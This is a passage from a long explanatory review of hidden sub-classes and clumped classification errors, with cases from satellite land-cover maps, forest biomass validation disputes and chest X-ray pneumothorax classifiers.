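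The merged classes are also broad classes with known sub-classes. The classifier missed between 33% and 49% of the pixels in each of the four merged groups, but only 17% of the floating aquatic plants and 23% of the black gum swamp, the two classes that were not merged. This is consistent with mixed classes being harder to classify, but those two classes may have been kept separate because they were already distinctive, and more than half of the pixels that the classifier labelled black gum were something else. A stronger test would break down the errors in each merged group by the original 21 field labels, to see whether one or two kinds of vegetation account for most of them, but Lo and Watson's tables give error rates only for the six groups.

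They did measure how the errors clumped, using Moran's *I* with all eight surrounding pixels as neighbours. In both areas it was strongly positive at the first lag, dropped sharply at the second and then declined slowly. Lo and Watson interpreted the shapes on the error map as follows:

- Lines were mistakes at the boundary between two kinds of vegetation.
- Small patches were islands of vegetation too small for the satellite to resolve, or too small for the scale of the reference map.
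- Large patches came from classes with similar brightness in the satellite's bands, or from a class that was distinct in those bands but missing from the labelling scheme.

The last possibility is nearly the same as a hidden sub-class. However, the explanations are based on how the patches look, and Lo and Watson did not test them separately.

The area with the more broken-up vegetation had the higher Moran's *I* at all ten lags. This conflicts with a simple account based on patch size, in which smaller patches should make errors at a given distance less alike. More boundaries mean more lines of errors, which may explain the result, but two areas are too few to confirm this.

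Lo and Watson also concluded that finer satellite images produce more strongly clumped errors. They based this on Moran's *I*, which declined as they thinned the error map by keeping every second pixel, then every third, and so on. Thinning measures how alike errors are at greater distances, so the decline shows that most of the clumping was short-range. It doesn't show the effect of coarser images, because a coarser satellite would blend the light from several pixels into one before classification. By the tenth lag, the thinned map of the smaller area had only 8 by 24 pixels, so the slight ups and downs that Lo and Watson took for weak periodicity may be noise.

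### Other causes of clumps

Each of the usual causes leaves a somewhat different trace:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and mixed pixels | Thin lines between classes | Remove pixels near boundaries |
| Haze or thin cloud | Patches that cut across land cover | Classify an image from another date |
| Misregistration | Opposite mistakes on opposite sides of a patch | Shift the map by a pixel and compare again |
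| Errors in the reference map | Patches that follow outlines drawn on the reference | Revisit some of them on the ground |
| Poorly placed training data | Patches unlike the training areas | Retrain on widely spread pixels |
| Hidden sub-class | Patches of one kind of ground, wherever it occurs | Split the class and test again |

A mixed pixel contains two kinds of ground cover. Landsat pixels in the Okefenokee study were 28.5 metres across, so a strip of shrubs ten metres wide never filled one. The classifier receives a blend of their signals, which may resemble a third class that isn't there.

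Misregistration means that the map and the reference don't line up. If a map lies one pixel too far east, a square wood ten pixels wide appears to have ten pixels of false forest along its eastern edge and ten of missing forest along its western edge. Lo and Watson kept their average misalignment to about 11 metres, or 0.38 of a pixel. Even a shift that small can put many pixels on the wrong side of a boundary in a landscape made of tiny patches.

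Reference data also have limits. The smallest patch in Lo and Watson's survey was four pixels, so a correctly classified island smaller than that could count as an error. *Impact of reference datasets and autocorrelation on classification accuracy* describes a forest study that began by correcting ground data recorded in the wrong places. It also states that autocorrelation in reference data can make accuracy look better than it is.

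### Testing a suspected sub-class

An analyst can combine these checks into a procedure for one class at a time, say non-forest:

1. Remove every pixel within one or two pixels of a class boundary, then repeat the join count on the rest. If the excess disappears, the clumps were probably boundary errors.
2. Group the remaining clumps by their measurements, such as average brightness in each band. Clumps that look alike but lie far apart are good candidates for a sub-class. Haze is more likely to affect one part of the image.
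3. Find out what the candidate is, then mark it everywhere it occurs, including places the classifier got right. Compare its error rate with that of the rest of the class.
4. Subtract from each pixel's error value (1 or 0) the error rate of its sub-class, and calculate Moran's *I* on what remains. If the sub-class explains the clumps, the result should be close to what chance would give.

The first step works well for large forests and fields, but it would remove much of the Okefenokee map, since every pixel in a two-by-two patch touches a boundary.

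The third step requires information that the classifier didn't use. A pixel-by-pixel classifier gives the same answer to every pixel with the same measurements, so its errors fall in particular ranges of brightness. Grouping the errors by brightness will therefore produce distinct groups with high error rates, even if the class has no real divisions and the errors are only its darkest or brightest members. A soil map, an aerial photograph or a site visit can show whether a group corresponds to anything on the ground.

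*Landsat Wildland Mapping Accuracy* (1980) describes two groups of pixels that occurred mainly on basalt flows but also appeared, wrongly, in woodland of pinyon pine and juniper. The mappers divided the woodland by the rock beneath it, assigning the stray pixels to medium-density woodland where the soil came from basalt and to sparse woodland where the rock was limestone. They could not have separated the two kinds of woodland by brightness alone.

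The fourth step also shows when a candidate is only partly right. In the earlier example, parkland is a fifth of non-forest, and the map is wrong on 60% of parkland and 5% of other non-forest. The errors of two pixels in the same patch have a correlation of 0.36. If the analyst marks all the parkland, the correlation in the remainder falls to zero. If half the parks are missing from the city's records and stay in the "other" group, it falls only to 0.24, so the analyst knows that something is still missing but not what it is.

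It is safer to choose the candidate on one part of the map and run the fourth step on another, because an analyst who tries enough ways of dividing a class will eventually find one that fits the clumps by chance.

Without this extra information, an error map shows only that the classifier and the reference disagree in clumps. A burnt hillside, a bank of haze, or a mistake in the reference could produce the same pattern. A hidden sub-class may also be present when the errors don't clump, since its members may be scattered as single pixels.

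### Mapping accuracy from place to place

Few projects can survey every pixel. With only a sample of checked points, an analyst can't count joins between neighbours, but can still ask whether accuracy varies across the map. UCGIS's *Thematic Accuracy Assessment* (2020) includes a part on spatial autocorrelation and on variation that differs from place to place. In 2005, the geographer Giles Foody proposed building a separate table of errors for each location from the check points around it. Alexis Comber and colleagues later used geographically weighted methods, in which nearer points count for more. In its simplest form, the estimate of accuracy at a place *u* is:

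```
Accuracy at u  =  Σi wi(u) · ci  /  Σi wi(u)
```

Here *ci* is 1 if the map is right at check point *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and the weight *wi(u)* shrinks as the point gets farther from *u*. Using only points mapped as forest gives the local chance that "forest" on the map is correct. Using only points that truly are forest gives the local share of forest that is mapped correctly. Either version can reveal a regional problem that isn't visible in the national figure.

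Local accuracy estimates are imprecise when they rest on few points. If 30 points near a town have equal weight and 24 of them are right, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. Including points from a wider area makes the estimate more precise but blurs the error map. At the density Lo and Watson used for their samples, about one point per 100 pixels, 30 points cover roughly 2.4 square kilometres, so a few hectares of hard-to-classify vegetation would barely affect the estimate.

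Local accuracy maps are best at finding sub-classes that concentrate in one region, such as a type of woodland that grows only on limestone. They can miss sub-classes that are spread evenly. For example, if parks make up a fifth of non-forest in every district of a city, the estimated accuracy for non-forest will be about 84% across the whole city, even though the classifier gets most of the parkland wrong.

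## Forest biomass maps: measuring accuracy when errors are clumped

Most maps come with an accuracy score, which map-makers calculate by comparing the map with the true values at a sample of test places. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so the score depends on how close the test places are to the training data and to one another. In 2020 and 2021, researchers disagreed sharply about what this means for maps of forest biomass, the above-ground weight of the trees.

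### A random forest in central Africa

Two widely used biomass maps of the tropics show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although their makers reported good accuracy for both. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) looked for an explanation by building a similar model and testing it in several ways. The data came from inventories of 11.8 million trees in 113 logging concessions across five countries. The team converted these into biomass estimates for one-kilometre squares and kept 28,225 after removing unreliable ones.

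The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its 36 inputs were nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil. It predicted biomass in tonnes per hectare rather than a class, so each error is the amount by which a prediction is too high or too low.

Ploton and colleagues first used ordinary *cross-validation*. They split the squares at random into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. They then split the squares into 44 geographic clusters, each up to 150 km across, and tested the model on one cluster at a time. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

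| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenths | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: predict the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

Another test held out one square at a time and removed all training squares within a given radius of it. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 with a 50 km radius, and practically zero beyond 100 km.

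Biomass in the data was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so a randomly chosen test square usually had training squares nearby with similar biomass. The model could use this similarity without being given coordinates, because climate, terrain and satellite readings together nearly identify a place. When Ploton and colleagues trained a second model to predict latitude and longitude from the same inputs, it was typically off by only 25 km. A third model, given only latitude and longitude, predicted biomass about as well as the full model.

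Tests for clumped errors would not have revealed the problem. Under ordinary cross-validation, the errors showed no spatial autocorrelation, because the model had already learned the local pattern from neighbouring squares.

Ploton and colleagues blamed spatial autocorrelation in general, not hidden sub-classes. They noted that errors can become autocorrelated when a model lacks an important variable that differs from place to place. An unrecorded forest type would be such a variable, but they did not test whether forest types played a part.

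### The case for a random sample

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that cross-validation with geographic clusters or buffers has "no theoretical underpinning" as a measure of map accuracy. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all *N* of its pixels:

```
Typical error of the map  =  √( (1/N) × Σi (predicted biomass at i − true biomass at i)² )
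```

Nobody can measure every pixel, but researchers can estimate this average from a *probability sample*, in which every pixel has a nonzero chance of selection and that chance is known for each pixel selected. Statisticians call this approach *design-based* because its guarantees come from how the sample was drawn, not from a model of the landscape.

Clumping does not bias an accuracy estimate made from randomly drawn test pixels. In both of the 100-pixel error maps from the beginning, scattered and clumped, a pixel drawn at random has a 16% chance of being wrong. If the first draw lands in the clump, the second is no more likely to land there. Test pixels that fall beside training pixels don't bias the estimate either, because the map contains pixels like that.

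Wadoux and colleagues tested this on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, which let them calculate the exact error of any new map. They drew 500 training pixels, trained a random forest, estimated its error by several methods and compared each estimate with the exact error. They repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts of training pixels.

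A fresh random sample of 500 test pixels gave unbiased estimates every time. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training pixels lay on a regular grid or at random, but too optimistic when they came in clusters. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three layouts. They removed whole areas from the training data, along with the kinds of environment found there, so the model was tested on conditions missing from that data. Ploton and colleagues had tried to prevent this in their buffer test by discarding test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

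The biomass values treated as truth in the Amazon experiment came from a model that used satellite images, and were probably easier to predict than real biomass. This matters little for comparing ways of estimating error, but it means the experiment can't show how well satellites measure real forests.

### What each side was estimating

Wadoux and colleagues wanted to measure the average error of one finished map, while Ploton and colleagues wanted to know how well a model predicts in places far from its training data, which they regarded as the purpose of such models. These two measures can differ widely for the same model.

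Suppose 80% of a map's pixels lie near training plots, where the root-mean-square error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare, and the rest lie more than 100 km away, where it is 82. The error for the whole map is then 62.4, which is what testing on a random sample of the map would give. Ordinary cross-validation would give about 56.5, because all its test squares lie near training plots, and a test with a 100 km buffer would give about 82. If only 20% of the map lay near training plots, the true error would be 77.6, and the buffer test would be much closer to it than ordinary cross-validation.

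The central African plots formed dense clusters with large gaps between them. Wadoux and colleagues also found ordinary cross-validation too optimistic for a similar layout, so the two groups agree more about this dataset than their papers' titles suggest. Ploton and colleagues used their results to map the expected R² according to each pixel's distance from the nearest plot, which is more informative than a single score from either method.

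Their most damaging finding is that, even with no buffer, the model with only coordinates did about as well as the one with satellite and environmental data. This suggests that, between plots, the map is little better than an interpolation. The finding does not depend on spatial cross-validation, so Wadoux and colleagues' argument does not affect it.

A random sample is the better way to measure a finished map's accuracy when one can be collected. In central Africa, this would mean sending crews to randomly chosen points in remote forest, which Wadoux and colleagues accept is not always feasible. Without a random sample, a map-maker has to choose between estimates that are probably biased in opposite directions.

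### Two forest classes in southern France

Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial dependence between training and test sets*, ran a similar comparison for a map of classes and then checked the scores against distant sites. They trained a random forest on data from 1,972 forest stands per class to separate conifers from broadleaved trees in Sentinel-2 satellite images of Hérault, a French department. Moran's *I* for the images fell to nearly zero at about 20 km, so they used that distance for their buffer.

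| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hérault: random half of the stands | 93.7% |
| Hérault: one stand per class held out at a time | 90.8% |
| Hérault: the same, without training stands within about 20 km | 82.1% |
| Tarn, a neighbouring department | 80.4% |
| Aveyron, another neighbouring department | 82.2% |

The buffered test predicted performance in the neighbouring departments well, and the ordinary tests overstated it by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that spatial cross-validation can estimate how a model will do somewhere new. It doesn't show how accurate a map of Hérault itself would be, because much of the forest there lies close to a training stand.

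Unlike the biomass study, this one had known sub-classes. The conifer class contained ten dominant species, unevenly represented, and the broadleaf class contained five. Conifers had the higher error rate. The difference was clearest in the buffered test, likely because a stand of an uncommon conifer often has a training stand of the same species nearby, which the buffer removes. Accuracy in the buffered test also stopped improving at about 50 training stands, when random selection reliably included eight of the ten conifer species.

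Karasiak and colleagues attributed the higher conifer error to the number of conifer species, their uneven frequency, and the smaller amount of conifer data. They reported error rates only for the two broad classes. Rates for each species would help separate these explanations.

### Land that is missing from the test

Karasiak and colleagues tested only pure stands of at least a hectare, and excluded a 20-metre strip along the edges. These exclusions made sense for comparing test methods, but a map of the whole department would include the excluded forest and could be less accurate there.

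The most extreme case is a kind of land that appears in neither the training data nor the test data. Foody, in *Impacts of ignorance on the accuracy of image classification and thematic mapping*, distinguishes *classification accuracy*, measured only on the classes used in training, from *map accuracy*, measured on everything in the mapped area. Most classifiers must give every pixel one of their trained classes, so they get every pixel of an omitted class wrong:

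```
Map accuracy  =  classification accuracy × share of the area covered by trained classes
```

Foody showed this with crops near Feltwell, England. He trained a classifier on sugar beet, wheat, barley, carrots and potatoes, but left out grass. Of 320 randomly chosen test cases, 17 were grass. Accuracy was 90.4% without the grass cases and 85.6% with them. The classifier had labelled nine of the 17 as carrots, so the share of "carrot" cases that really were carrots fell from 96.6% to 74.3%. The share of real carrots that it found stayed at 87.8%, because adding grass to the test doesn't change how the carrots were labelled.

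The gap can be much larger. Foody examined a published crop map with a reported accuracy of up to 94.5%. He compared it with a global land-cover map and estimated that untrained classes covered about 38% of the area. These included a town, most of which the crop map appeared to show as maize. By his formula, at most about 58% of the whole crop map could be right.

Unlike an omitted class, a hidden sub-class has a correct label, and the classifier may get some of it right. In the earlier parkland example, a test set with no parks would give a non-forest accuracy of 95%, when the true figure is 84%.

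Such gaps arise easily when people collect reference data one class at a time and then split it into training and test sets, because any kind of land they overlooked is missing from both. A random sample of the map would include that land roughly in proportion to its area, but only if the analysts keep the points that are hard to label. Foody notes that the people checking one global land-cover map discarded points when interpreters could not agree on a label.

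### How much a cluster of test pixels is worth

Visiting 1,000 separate places is expensive, so people often check a block of pixels at each place they visit. If they choose the blocks at random, the estimated error rate is unbiased, but clumping makes it less precise because a second wrong pixel from the same park adds less new information than one from elsewhere.

Suppose *n* test pixels come in clusters of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two pixels in a cluster. Adding up the errors in a cluster gives *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. The variance of the estimate is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent pixels. Dividing the number of pixels by that factor gives the *effective sample size*:

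```
Effective sample size  =  n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )
```

With the correlation of 0.44 calculated earlier for a forest map with an 8% error rate, 1,000 pixels in clusters of 25 are worth 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.44), or about 87 independent pixels. Other layouts give the following results:

| Test pixels | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin around an 8% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate pixels | 1,000 | ±1.7 points |
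| 200 clusters of 5 | 362 | ±2.8 points |
| 40 clusters of 25 | 87 | ±5.7 points |
| 40 clusters of 100 | 90 | ±5.6 points |

Quadrupling the number of pixels in each cluster barely narrows the margin of error, while spreading the original 1,000 pixels over five times as many clusters halves it. The correlation of 0.44 assumes that each cluster falls inside a single patch. If two pixels in a cluster share a patch only 80% of the time, the correlation is 0.35 and the 40 clusters of 25 give the same precision as about 106 independent pixels.

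Results from very large test sets can therefore look more precise than they are. Karasiak and colleagues reported the Aveyron result as 82.2 ± 0.01%, based on 369,164 pixels per class. That margin apparently reflects variation across 30 random draws of broadleaf pixels from the same stands. Using different stands would probably change the result by much more than 0.01 percentage points.

### Adding up pixels over a region

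Correlated errors also affect anyone who adds up a map, for example to report the biomass of a province. If every pixel is uncertain by σ, the uncertainty of the average over *n* pixels is:

```
Uncertainty of the average  =  σ × √( 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r̄ )
```

Here *r̄* is the average correlation between the errors of all pairs of pixels in the region. The first term shrinks as the region grows, but the second shrinks only if *r̄* does. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, each uncertain by 50 tonnes per hectare, an average correlation of only 0.05 raises the uncertainty of the average from 0.5 to 11.2 tonnes per hectare. By the effective-sample-size formula, those 10,000 pixels are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

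The July 2026 guidelines by Sialelli and colleagues call this one of the largest gaps between current practice and what reliable regional reporting requires. They cite Wadoux and Heuvelink, two of the critics of spatial cross-validation, who found that several prominent studies had ignored the correlation and greatly understated the uncertainty of their totals. They also describe a study of forest parcels in New York State by Johnson and colleagues, which included four sources of uncertainty. For most parcels, the largest source was the model's remaining error, mainly because that error was spatially correlated.

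An uncertainty value for each pixel can't solve the problem, even if every value is right, because it doesn't show how the errors at any two pixels are related. Measuring how much the predictions of several models differ doesn't solve it either. Sialelli and colleagues explain that models trained on the same data tend to learn the same regional biases, so their predictions agree where they are all wrong.

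Wadoux and Heuvelink's solution is *block kriging*. An analyst measures the map's errors at check points, fits a curve showing how their similarity falls with distance, and uses it to estimate the correlation for every pair of pixels in the region. This requires many check points, some of them close together. The curve may also differ from region to region, as it would if one region had large patches of a hard-to-map forest type and another had small ones. Sialelli and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, measuring the correlation in a few ecologically distinct regions.

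The alternative is to estimate the total from a probability sample and use the map only to organise the sampling. Suppose a map shows 300 square kilometres of forest and 700 of non-forest, and someone checks 100 random points in each. If 80 of the "forest" points and 5 of the "non-forest" points are truly forest, the estimated forest area is 0.80 × 300 + 0.05 × 700, or 275 square kilometres. The 95% margin of error is about 38 square kilometres, however clumped the map's errors are, because it depends only on the sample. But a district with a tenth of the land would contain only about 20 of the 200 points, so a reliable figure for that district would require checking more points there.

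## Chest X-rays: failures hidden by a good average

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and they take more X-rays while the drain is in place. Hospital archives therefore hold many X-rays of pneumothoraces that are already being treated. A classifier trained on such an archive learns a single class, "pneumothorax", with two hidden sub-classes, treated patients and the untreated patients a hospital needs it to find.

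### Treated and untreated patients

The 2020 version of *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, by the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, examines a publicly available neural network trained on CXR-14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The dataset has labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked which X-rays in the test set showed a drain, and found one in about 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

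| Pneumothoraces | AUC | Share found, at a threshold that also flags half of the other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a pneumothorax than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's alarms were also less reliable for untreated patients. They were right 90% of the time on X-rays with a drain and 60% on those without.

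If every sub-class is compared with the same X-rays, the overall AUC is the average of the sub-class AUCs, weighted by how common each sub-class is. A common, easy sub-class can keep the overall figure high. The published figures don't quite fit this rule. With 80% of cases treated, the average would be 0.91, but an overall AUC of 0.87 implies that about 60% were treated. The paper does not explain the difference.

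### Is the drain to blame?

The gap does not prove that the network relied on drains, because the untreated cases may have been harder. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists often miss them too.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, provide a better test. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital and recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes also appeared in 293 of the 2,302 X-rays without a pneumothorax. The team, which included staff of the equipment maker Siemens Healthineers, tested several networks, including an intermediate and a final version of its own:

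| One-sided pneumothoraces | AUC, intermediate network | AUC, final network |
|---|---|---|
| All 677 | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| 507 with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| 170 without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The width of the air gap can't explain the difference in performance. It was under a centimetre in 40% of cases with a tube and 41% of those without, and over two centimetres in 28% and 32%, respectively.

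Rueckel and colleagues also compared pneumothoraces without tubes to healthy lungs with tubes. The intermediate network did no better than guessing, even for large pneumothoraces. When they instead compared pneumothoraces with tubes to healthy lungs without them, its AUC rose as high as 0.856. A tube evidently raised the network's score whether or not there was a pneumothorax.

For the final network, people outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in every training image of a pneumothorax, to focus training on the disease itself. This reduced the effect of tubes but did not remove it, especially for small pneumothoraces. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the final network was also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few images from the hospital that supplied the test images.

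Another option is to exclude treated patients. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed and tested only on images without drains. Both had AUCs above 0.94, but this doesn't show how they would perform on a ward where many patients have drains.

### Four conditions for poor performance

A misleading cue such as the drain is one of four conditions that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link to poor performance on a sub-class. The other three are rarity, labels that are often wrong, and distinguishing features that are hard to see.

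They tested the effects of rarity and poor labels directly on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five equally common sub-classes. The class "marine mammals", for example, includes dolphins. They trained a network on the broad classes only, then calculated its accuracy on each sub-class. Accuracy on the worst sub-class could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on its class as a whole.

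To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the sub-class labels within each class, much as a join-count test shuffles errors on a map. The variance in accuracy between sub-classes fell by an average of 66%. They then retrained the network after changing the training data for one sub-class at a time:

| Training data | Marine mammals | Dolphins | Outdoor scenes | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
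| Unchanged | 69% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| Three quarters of the sub-class removed | 65% | 64% | 82% | 71% |
| A quarter of the sub-class mislabelled | 67% | 73% | 82% | 73% |

Dolphins are a fifth of the marine mammals in the test, so a 14-point drop in accuracy on dolphins lowers the accuracy of the whole class by only about 3 points. Someone who saw only the class figures might not notice the problem.

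The medical datasets can't separate the conditions as cleanly. One network found hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Based on the published percentages, it missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The AUCs for these sub-classes did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. Only the share of fractures detected at the threshold the network used differed significantly.

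Networks can perform well on rare sub-classes. MURA, a collection of X-rays of arms and hands, has only the labels "normal" and "abnormal". Metal implants made up just 11% of the abnormal cases, but metal is obvious on an X-ray, and the network's AUC for them was 0.98. Its AUC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common kind of abnormality at 43%. The lower AUC could be due to label errors, since the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, or to the disease being hard to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that this failure would harm patients. They suspected that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels for those findings unreliable.

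### Three ways to measure the effect

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the method used for the hip fractures, MURA and CIFAR-100 *schema completion*. Experts list the sub-classes that matter, label them in the test data and calculate performance on each. The training data can stay as they are. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes tests on relevant subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US regulator.

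The method can only find problems with sub-classes on the list. An expert who divided pneumothoraces by size and cause might never think to record drains. Labelling is also slow, and a new treatment or disease can make the list outdated.

*Error auditing*, in which someone looks for a pattern in the network's mistakes, revealed the drain problem. The auditor needs to compare the mistakes with the cases the network got right. Suppose 20% of pneumothoraces are untreated, and the network misses 15% of those and 1% of the rest. About 79% of its misses are then untreated, which is suspicious only because untreated cases make up 20% of all pneumothoraces. An audit takes less work than a complete set of labels, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare sub-class may produce too few mistakes to show one.

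The third method is *algorithmic measurement*, in this case *k-means clustering*. The program took the embeddings of all the test images in a class and divided them into two, three, four or five clusters. For each number of clusters, it picked the two that differed most in error rate, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. From these pairs, it returned the one whose centres were farthest apart. The table below shows how common each known sub-class was in the two clusters:

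| Class and sub-class | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax: drains | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Carnivores: bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes: forest | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household items: lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA abnormal: metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA abnormal: degenerative | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering separated pneumothoraces with drains from those without them well, even though the program had no labels for drains. It failed on MURA, even though the network performed very differently on metal and on degenerative disease. A person would still have to look at the images in a cluster to work out what they had in common, which may not be obvious when only 36% of them are bears. Researchers have since developed more elaborate automatic searches.

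### Clumps of patients

The network gives one answer for each X-ray, so there is no error map on which to count joins. Its errors cluster by type of patient, so two untreated patients can be "near" each other even if they are in different cities.

Distance over the ground matters again when similar patients go to the same place. Suppose a network misses 10% of treated pneumothoraces and 40% of untreated ones. These invented rates give very different results in different parts of a hospital:

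| Where the network is used | Share untreated | Share of pneumothoraces missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 20% | 16% |
| Surgical ward | 5% | 11.5% |
| Emergency department | 90% | 37% |

The network is the same in each row. An emergency department that bought it based on the 16% figure would miss more than twice as many cases as it expected.

This also affects trials at several clinics. In the extreme case where every clinic sees only one kind of patient, the covariance formula derived from Poole's model gives a correlation of 0.0144 / 0.1344, or about 0.11, between misses at the same clinic. A trial with 50 pneumothoraces at each of 20 such clinics has 1,000 cases, but they provide only about as much information as 160 independent ones. Most real clinics see a mixture, so the loss would be smaller.

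Hospitals may also use a classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. In the study by Rueckel and colleagues, X-rays with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a report. A network that gives high scores to X-rays that show drains would move patients who are already being treated ahead of untreated patients in the queue.

### A commercial network that found untreated cases

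In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) looked for the same weakness in a commercial product from Annalise.ai (which now sells under the name Harrison.ai) and did not find it. The product's network had been trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains.

The test set contained 2,557 X-ray examinations, 57% from a private Australian radiology company and the rest from a public American dataset. Three chest radiologists labelled each one, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. The set included 166 simple pneumothoraces (65 without a drain) and 49 tension pneumothoraces (39 without a drain). In a tension pneumothorax, the trapped air has pushed the heart and other structures towards the opposite lung.

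| Examinations | AUC, simple pneumothorax | AUC, tension pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Patient not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

The "no drain" row includes only examinations without a drain, both with and without a pneumothorax. A network that detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.5 on these examinations. An AUC of 0.986 is therefore good evidence that this network could recognise untreated pneumothoraces, and that the CXR-14 network's failure is avoidable.

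The study did not report how well the product distinguished untreated pneumothoraces from patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, the comparison on which Rueckel and colleagues' intermediate network failed completely. The company could have made this comparison, because the test set contained roughly 170 such patients. The study also did not report the share of untreated cases that the product found at its working threshold. In the hip fracture study, that measure revealed a problem that the AUC did not.

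Seah and colleagues attribute the good result to the 124 labels. If they are right, the result supports the argument about hidden sub-classes, because drains were not hidden from this network. But they did not train a second network without the extra labels, so their explanation is untested. They point out that performance fell most for patients who were not upright, the only tested group without its own training label, but acknowledge that pneumothoraces are also harder to see in those patients.

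The company funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. One of them was among the radiologists who labelled the test set. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no interests. The more important limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that the test data came from the same population as the training data. A hospital elsewhere might have kinds of patient that neither set contained.

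A later version of the product did show signs of a weak sub-class. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) used the same test set to measure how well the network distinguished correctly placed tubes and catheters from misplaced ones. It did worst on thin catheters inserted through the arm, particularly when the tip had stopped near the armpit. All ten misplaced breathing tubes that the network missed were in patients with another tube or instrument in the gullet. This may mean little, since patients on a breathing tube often also have a feeding tube. The paper does not report how many of the patients whose breathing tubes were classified correctly also had something in the gullet.

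### Groups without labels

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an automatic search could find failures that hospital records do not reveal. Their classifier checked chest X-rays for an enlarged heart. The records for each X-ray gave 20 attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases. The search instead used the classifier's outputs and embeddings from a separate general-purpose network to divide the images into 15 groups.

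Accuracy was around 90% in most of the 15 groups but below 60% in some. Dividing patients by the recorded attributes produced no group with accuracy that low. The weak groups did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity, so a standard check for differences between demographic groups would probably have missed them.

Part of the contrast arises because Bissoto and colleagues gave each image the average accuracy of all the groups it belonged to across the 20 attributes, which pulls the results towards the middle. The search also used the classifier's outputs to form the groups, so it could put misclassified images together even if they had little else in common.

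In their skin-lesion results, the search found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that a second network classified correctly only 5% of the time. The network must have called about 700 of the benign lesions malignant. When cancer is rare, almost any collection of lesions that a network calls malignant will be mostly false alarms. Lesions in the same group did tend to have similar colour and size, which suggests that the groups were more than arbitrary collections of errors. But without labels for the true sub-classes, nobody can check whether this group is one of them.

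A test with artificial sub-classes gave clearer results. Bissoto and colleagues added hospital tags and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, more often when the heart was enlarged, so that both became misleading cues. They treated the lines as known and the tags as hidden. Comparing X-rays with and without lines did not reveal the larger gap in accuracy, which the tags caused. The automatic search used no labels for either cue but still found groups whose accuracy matched that of the true sub-classes. However, tags are easy to see, and real differences between patients may be much less distinct.

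### Later clinical audits

Recent tests of commercial products have found that performance varies widely between products and with the size of the pneumothorax. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) describes a British comparison of nine products on the same 394 X-rays. Individual products found between 54.3% and 92.5% of the pneumothoraces. Carey's preview of the results doesn't separate patients with and without drains.

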